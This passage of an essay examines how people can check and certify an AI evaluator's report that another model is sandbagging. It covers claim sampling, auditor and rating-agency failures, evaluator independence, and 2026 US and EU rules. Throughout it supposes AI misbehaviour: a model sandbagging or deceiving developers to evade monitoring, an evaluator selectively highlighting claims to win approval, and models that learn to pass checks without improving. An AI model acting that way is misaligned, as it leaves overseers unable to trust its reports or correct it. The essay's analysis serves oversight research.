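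The second premise exaggerates what current systems can do. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. That is a large difference, but about half of the people who talked to the AI still didn't support the policy. A might also refuse to argue for anything it had found to be false. Its explanations would then be better evidence, but people could learn of this refusal only from A's record, since a source that argued for falsehoods could write just as well.

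### Particulars that a reader can look up

The best reply to the argument is that an explanation can also show people where to look. If A says "In run 212, B obtained the administrator's password and stopped two commands later", the security expert can check a particular place in the log, whereas "B seemed evasive throughout" gives her nothing to check. If the log doesn't show B obtaining the password, the claim is wrong, however persuasive A is.

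Specific details help less if the reader has no time to read the surrounding text. Some of the models that Wen and colleagues trained supported wrong answers with genuine but selective quotations, which caused trouble even for judges who compared them with the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, so a judge would have had to read 1,250 words a minute to finish one in the three minutes allowed. Judges could find a quoted sentence in that time but could hardly read everything the model had left out.

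Explanations seem more likely to reduce over-reliance when they tell people how a system goes wrong. In research that Kim and colleagues reviewed for their adviser study, Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that feedback about an automated system's limits and typical errors helped people avoid relying on it too much or too little. Other studies found that statements of uncertainty affect how much people rely on an AI, and that people accept some of its outputs and reject others after checking them. None of this work concerned reports about dangerous models. An explanation can also replace checking, as a critic's opinion did for Elasky and colleagues' judge models.

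A's explanation would therefore be most useful if it included the points A is least sure of and the facts that would prove the explanation wrong. An admission such as "I couldn't tell whether B knew about the time limit in 14 of these runs" makes the report less impressive, but it helps the expert see where to focus.

### Choosing which claims to check

Suppose A's full report makes 120 factual claims about B's runs, and the security expert needs two hours to check each one properly. Checking them all would take her six working weeks. She has three days, which is enough to check 12.

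A chose which 12 claims the summary highlights, so an expert who checks only those and finds them all true has learned little about the other 108. If A's training had rewarded it for approval, it would probably highlight the claims that stand up best to checking. Even an honest evaluator would tend to highlight the ones it was surest of.

Suppose 12 of the 120 claims are false, none of them in the summary, and A's conclusion depends on eight claims, two of which are false. The expert could check the highlighted claims, 12 claims picked at random, or the eight that the conclusion depends on plus four others picked at random.

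| How she chooses 12 claims | Chance of finding any false claim | Chance of finding a false claim that the conclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 in the summary | 0% | 0% |
| 12 at random | 74% | 19% |
| The 8 that matter most, plus 4 at random | 100% | 100% |

If the claims are picked at random, the chance that all of them are true is (108/120) × (107/119) × … × (97/109), or about 26%, so the chance of finding at least one false claim is about 74%. The chance of missing both of the false claims that matter is (108 × 107)/(120 × 119), or 81%.

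To find the claims that matter, the expert can ask, for each claim, whether the conclusion would still hold if that claim were false. She should do this herself, because if she asks A, then A is again choosing which claims she checks. An opposing evaluator, as in a debate, could point out claims she missed. Du and colleagues' results are a reason not to guess from A's written reasoning which claims led A to its verdict. But she only needs to know which claims support the conclusion, and she can work that out from the report even if A reached its verdict in some other way.

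Random checks, by contrast, help her estimate how careful A was in the parts she has no time to check. If she picked 12 claims at random and one was false, she should expect about ten false claims among the report's 120. If all 12 were true, she could be 95% confident only that no more than 25 of the 120 were false. Because that guarantee is weak, she has good reason to check the most important claims directly.

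She should also choose her random claims after A has finished the report. If people always check the same kind of claim, and A's developer uses the results to train it, A may get better at passing the checks without getting better at anything else. Wen and colleagues saw this happen when students judged a model's programs. Before training, the model's faulty programs usually failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some faulty programs passed all three to five of the student's tests.

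Checking the claims in the report can't reveal what A left out. The expert should therefore spend some of her three days reading runs that A doesn't cite, again chosen at random. If one in ten of those runs contained a sign that B really was bad at hacking, she would have a slightly better than even chance of finding one by reading seven.

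## Who can certify, and what gives a certificate its authority

Suppose the security expert spends her three days on A's report and finds no mistake that matters. She can tell her colleagues what she checked. But regulators, customers and the public have seen neither B nor the transcripts. They need a body they can hold to account to tell them they may rely on A's claim. One simple argument is that no such body could be entitled to do this.

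### The regress

1. A body is entitled to certify a claim only if it can check the claim.
2. People can't check A's claim that B is sandbagging without help from an AI.
3. So a human certifier has to rely on another AI, E, to check it.
4. The certifier may rely on E only if somebody has certified that E is reliable.
5. People can't check whether E is reliable without help from an AI either.
6. So whoever certifies E has to rely on yet another AI, which also needs certifying, and so on.

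The chain could go on forever, go round in a circle (if A vouched for E), or end with an AI that nobody had checked. Hardwig's chain of experts ended in physicists who each understood their part of the evidence, but this chain may contain nobody who understands any of it.

The first premise is plausible because readers would learn nothing from a certificate issued by a body that couldn't check the claim. The second is hard to deny after the Hugging Face investigation, in which three capable people could read only a small part of the transcripts. A panel of people and AIs doesn't stop the regress by itself, because the AIs' share of the judgement still needs certifying if the people can't check it.

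### Where the chain can stop

The second premise is true of A's claim as a whole but false of many of its parts. A program can confirm the quotations, and the expert can check all eight claims on which the conclusion depends. But she can't determine this way why B stopped its attack. Partial checks therefore entitle a certifier to vouch for parts of the report, and perhaps to say how probable the rest is.

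The fifth premise is the weakest. People can measure E's reliability without following its reasoning if they plant the faults themselves, and such a test could serve as a licensing exam for evaluators. The chain of certification then ends with a test whose answers people already know. A defender of the regress can correctly reply that nobody has certified that natural faults resemble planted ones, but the certifier then has to disclose one uncertain assumption instead of checking an endless series of AIs.

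A certifier can also vouch for a procedure and leave the conclusion to the reader. A notary who witnesses a signature certifies that this person signed this document today, without vouching for the document's truth. A certifier could likewise state that A received the complete transcripts, that its instructions were the published ones, that it had the stated error rates in a trial, and that it has now raised an alarm about B. People can check all of this, and each reader can then judge how likely B is to be dangerous.

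The drawback is that a developer can follow a useless procedure perfectly. Many readers will also take "certified" to mean "true" or "safe for anything". In AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers are planning AI-human hybrid to prevent rogue models*, Sarah Myers West points out that nobody judges a drug safe for every use. Researchers test it for a specific illness, dose and type of patient. A certificate for B would similarly need to specify what it covers, such as which tools and users.

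Liability gives a certifier a reason not to sign what it hasn't checked, though it doesn't make the certifier better at checking. Suppose a firm charges $2 million to certify B as safe and must pay $50 million if B proves dangerous. After A's alarm, the firm thinks there is a 30% chance that B is dangerous. If half of all such faults are discovered, the firm should expect to pay $7.5 million, so it will refuse to sign. If only one in ten is discovered, it should expect to pay $1.5 million, so signing is profitable. Since dangerous tendencies may stay hidden for years, liability could be a weak deterrent where checking is hardest. A firm that is liable for missed dangers but not for false alarms also has a reason to refuse to certify safe models.

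### What accountants promise, and how rating agencies failed

Investors rely on a large company's audited accounts even though nobody checks every transaction. Under international auditing standards, an audit provides "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Auditors examine samples, test the company's own controls, and ask banks and customers to confirm the company's records of its dealings with them. They conclude that the accounts are fair in all material respects, which allows for errors too small to affect an investor's decision.

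The standards also allow an auditor to use a specialist's work, such as a valuation of an oil field. The auditor has to assess the specialist's competence and objectivity, and remains solely responsible for the opinion. This rule would suit A quite well, since a certifier could use A's findings but couldn't blame A if they were wrong.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Accountants have detailed rules about what counts as a correct figure, but there is no agreement on how much sandbagging is material. An auditor who doubts a cash balance can write to the bank, but no third party keeps a record of B's motives. And bad audits tend to come to light, because a company that invents its profits eventually runs out of money.

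Even with these advantages, auditors have failed badly. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron, which had hidden large debts, collapsed the following year. In 2002 Congress barred audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the firms.

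Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, did worse. The largest agencies get most of their fees from the issuers. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of those were later downgraded. The fees were one cause. Another was that the agencies' models underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time, a mistake much like treating two similar evaluators as independent.

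Better evidence about the fees comes from the 1970s. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that in the years between, Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the changes to auditing were all made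 at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the new payment arrangement contributed. The repeated measurements may have mattered most, and measurements are easier to repeat on a chimney than on a model that might recognise a test.

### The candidates

Five kinds of body could plausibly certify A's claim about B.

| Certifier | Competence | Access | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
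| Developer | Knows B best | Complete | Profits from the release | Answers to customers, courts and regulators |
| Paid private auditor | Strong on company controls, less proven on model behaviour | Set by contract or law | The developer usually chooses and pays it | Contract, reputation and, in places, registration |
| Non-profit evaluator | Strong, but with few staff | Often short, on the developer's terms | Often takes no fee, but needs the developer's goodwill | Mostly reputation |
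| Government institute | Varies by country | By agreement or by law | No sales to protect, but subject to politics | Answers to ministers, legislators and courts |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on who does it | Close to an employee's | For now, often paid by the developer | Unsettled |

Some people in government would leave most of the work to developers. A White House official told the journalist Maria Curi that the companies have the most expertise and that "these people are not 12-year-olds" (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). The official has a point about the companies' expertise, but the rating agencies had expertise too. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told Curi that the companies' disclosures depend on their goodwill, which he doesn't think is enough.

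#### Time, access and methods

Outside evaluators mostly complain about having too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and narrowed its assessment to fit, but got only four days. NPR contrasts this with AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions that several evaluators have adopted. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The security expert would have needed six working weeks just to check every claim in A's report.

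Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and "can almost dictate terms". An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but it usually learns nothing about the model if it does, and the developer can ask someone else. METR also had to negotiate its terms at OpenAI, which let the company redact most non-public information. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months, so a certifier with four days would have to choose a much narrower question.

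More time wouldn't fix the methods. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI, and that each step from a model to a system to a group of agents adds sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to generalize results beyond the specific settings that testers tried. But he also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks to pursue goals beyond them. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, still counts evaluations among the best evidence available. Their remarks to NPR provide much stronger support for a certificate that reports a test result than for one that predicts behaviour.

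#### The dispute over neutrality

Some critics doubt that the best-known evaluators are neutral. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But NPR reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, because it needs access to unreleased models and free computing. METR shares a building with some of the companies' staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

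Critics have also faulted some people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophes. Curi says some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies.

These complaints allege opposite biases. Someone with friends at OpenAI might be too quick to clear its models, while someone convinced that AI threatens humanity might be too quick to raise an alarm. As with A, a reader who suspects only leniency should still take the evaluator's alarms seriously. Neither complaint shows that any particular finding is wrong, and people who can inspect the quoted passages don't have to rely on the evaluator's character.

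Excluding everyone with ties to the companies would also leave fewer qualified certifiers. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom lobbies for independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. A certifier with no connections might know too little to notice that A was wrong.

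People have also proposed more unusual candidates. According to Curi, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser called for the programmer John Carmack to step in. A single programmer would have the same difficulty A originally had, since he couldn't read the transcripts either.

#### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Accenture's evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. An evaluator with that much access could find out that B's developer had run A and said nothing about the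 result, which outsiders usually can't do.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but wants the money to come eventually from governments or a pooled fund, which would resemble the arrangement in Gujarat. NPR adds that Accenture already promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship, and that the two firms' press releases didn't address the potential conflict. Congress forbade many arrangements of this kind for accountants after Enron. The Tribune also reports that Anthropic is discussing similar pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own resources. There are no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or publish. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

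#### Governments

A government institute doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) describes agreements, announced in May, that give the US government early access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But companies can lobby governments. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a draft executive order would have allowed 90 days for reviewing new models, but after industry objected, the order President Trump signed in June allowed 30 days.

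The review is voluntary. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that in August the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish the review's framework. If a government approved B under criteria that outsiders couldn't read, people would know that B had passed without knowing what standards it had met.

### What the law required in December 2026

None of the main measures in the United States or the European Union sets up a body to certify that a frontier model (one of the most capable) is safe or dangerous. Most concern whether companies follow their own procedures.

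| Measure | Who examines | What they examine | Status | Rule on AI-produced findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Whether a large developer has followed the Act's safety and disclosure rules | Compulsory every year from 2028 | None in the audit rules |
| California SB 813 | Organisations the state designates | Risks of AI systems, for developers who want this | Voluntary, with criteria due by 2028 | None |
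| California AB 1405 | Registered AI auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registration compulsory from 2029 | None |
| EU AI Act | European Commission or its experts | Compliance and systemic risks | In force | None specific to evaluators |
| White House accord | External auditor hired by the company | Whether internal controls work | Voluntary | None reported |

#### Illinois

Illinois passed the first state law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, and the lead auditor signs to certify the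 results. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the outcome.

The developer still chooses the auditor and pays it every year, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient, as the rating agencies did. The Act also lets the developer forbid copying and require auditors to read confidential material on its premises. Under those conditions, an auditor might not be able to run its own AI on the transcripts and might have to use the developer's, as METR did with Sol.

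The Act requires the report to describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. This should make an auditor disclose if an AI reviewed that information, but the audit rules set no standard for how good the AI has to be.

The Act's incident rules raise a harder case. A developer must tell the state within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has happened. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Suppose A reports that B has done this while working inside the company, and A's alarms are right 30% of the time. The Act doesn't say whether that is enough for a reasonable belief. The company could reasonably take the report as grounds to check the logs at once, but it would also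 have a motive to delay.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's Attorney General can enforce. A month's pause for B would cost $20 million, so a company that broke the rules to avoid the pause could pay the fine and still save money.

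#### California

California considered giving certificates much more power. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil claims over models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Another version, listed in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

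The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 does neither. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and set out how it could withdraw a designation. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the standards is relevant but not conclusive. The agency must also announce that publishing its criteria doesn't endorse any model, so the state vouches for the organisations' expertise but leaves judgments about models to them.

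The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more closely. From 2029, auditors must register before they audit the controls that state law requires. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must explain the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. Each report must state the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the evidence, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. A firm that used A would have good reason to publish A's error rates and disclose how few transcripts a person had read.

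Auditors may not evaluate their own work either, including systems they designed or operated for the company under audit. This rule doesn't clearly cover a firm that uses the company's model to judge that same model, since the firm didn't build it. The definition of an auditor includes people, partnerships and corporations, so A couldn't register and a human firm would have to sign.

#### The European Union

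The EU's AI Act lets a public body examine AI models directly. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must test them and reduce the risks. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. A panel of scientists can alert the office to a danger.

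The Commission can then require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the AI Office received A's warning about B, it could demand the access needed to test B, which no American evaluator can do. But developers don't need its approval before releasing a model, and its experts would have to work through the same pile of transcripts. As NPR notes, the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

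#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to four layers of control: it monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent board committee reads the audit reports and makes the company fix the problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls the commitments voluntary, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

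On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards it would check. The board committees only "aim" to meet by the end of January. This arrangement could catch a company whose monitoring is broken, but it gives A's claim about B no obvious route to anyone who could certify it.

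### How courts treat what machines report

If B harms someone after its release, A's alarm could end up in court. A lawyer might use it to show that the company had received a warning, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether A was right. But if she wants to use it to prove that B was sandbagging, the court has to decide whether A is reliable enough to listen to.

American courts generally treat machine output more like an instrument reading than testimony. The rule against hearsay, which excludes many statements made outside court, applies to statements by people. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that coordinates on a map weren't hearsay because Google Earth had placed them there automatically. That reasoning would keep the hearsay rule from excluding A's report, but no lawyer can usefully cross-examine A about its motives, so the court needs some other protection.

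Federal Rule of Evidence 702 guards against unreliable testimony from human experts. The side calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that her knowledge will help the court, that she has enough facts, that her methods are reliable, and that she has applied them reliably to the case. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists accept it, and what its known error rate is. A's trial on planted faults would supply an error rate, but A's opponents would dispute whether A had applied its methods reliably to B, because the trial may not show how A performs on B.

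The current US evidence rules leave a gap when someone offers a machine's output without an expert witness. To close it, the committee that drafts the rules published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. The proposal would hold machine-generated evidence to Rule 702's standards if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. It exempts simple scientific instruments such as thermometers, but that exemption would not cover A. Public comment closed in February 2026. Even if the proposal passes every later stage, including review by the Supreme Court and Congress, it can't take effect before December 2027.

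England took the opposite approach, with terrible results. A 1984 law had required anyone using a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that computers worked unless someone produced evidence that they didn't.

During those years the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which showed money missing from many local branches. Between 1999 and 2015 UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about changing the presumption.

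A system that is nearly always right can still implicate many innocent people. If Horizon had wrongly reported a serious shortfall in only one monthly account in 10,000, a network of 12,000 branches would have produced about 14 false shortfalls a year, or over 200 in 15 years. The presumption also put the burden on branch managers to show that the figures were wrong, even though the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that might have proved it.

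A presumption that evaluators work correctly would do similar harm. If A cleared B and B later injured someone, that person would have to show that A was wrong, while the developer held the transcripts, the instructions and A itself. California's abandoned presumption of reasonable care would have put injured people in much the same position. Under the final law, the developer can still show the court its audit, and the court can ask what the auditor checked.
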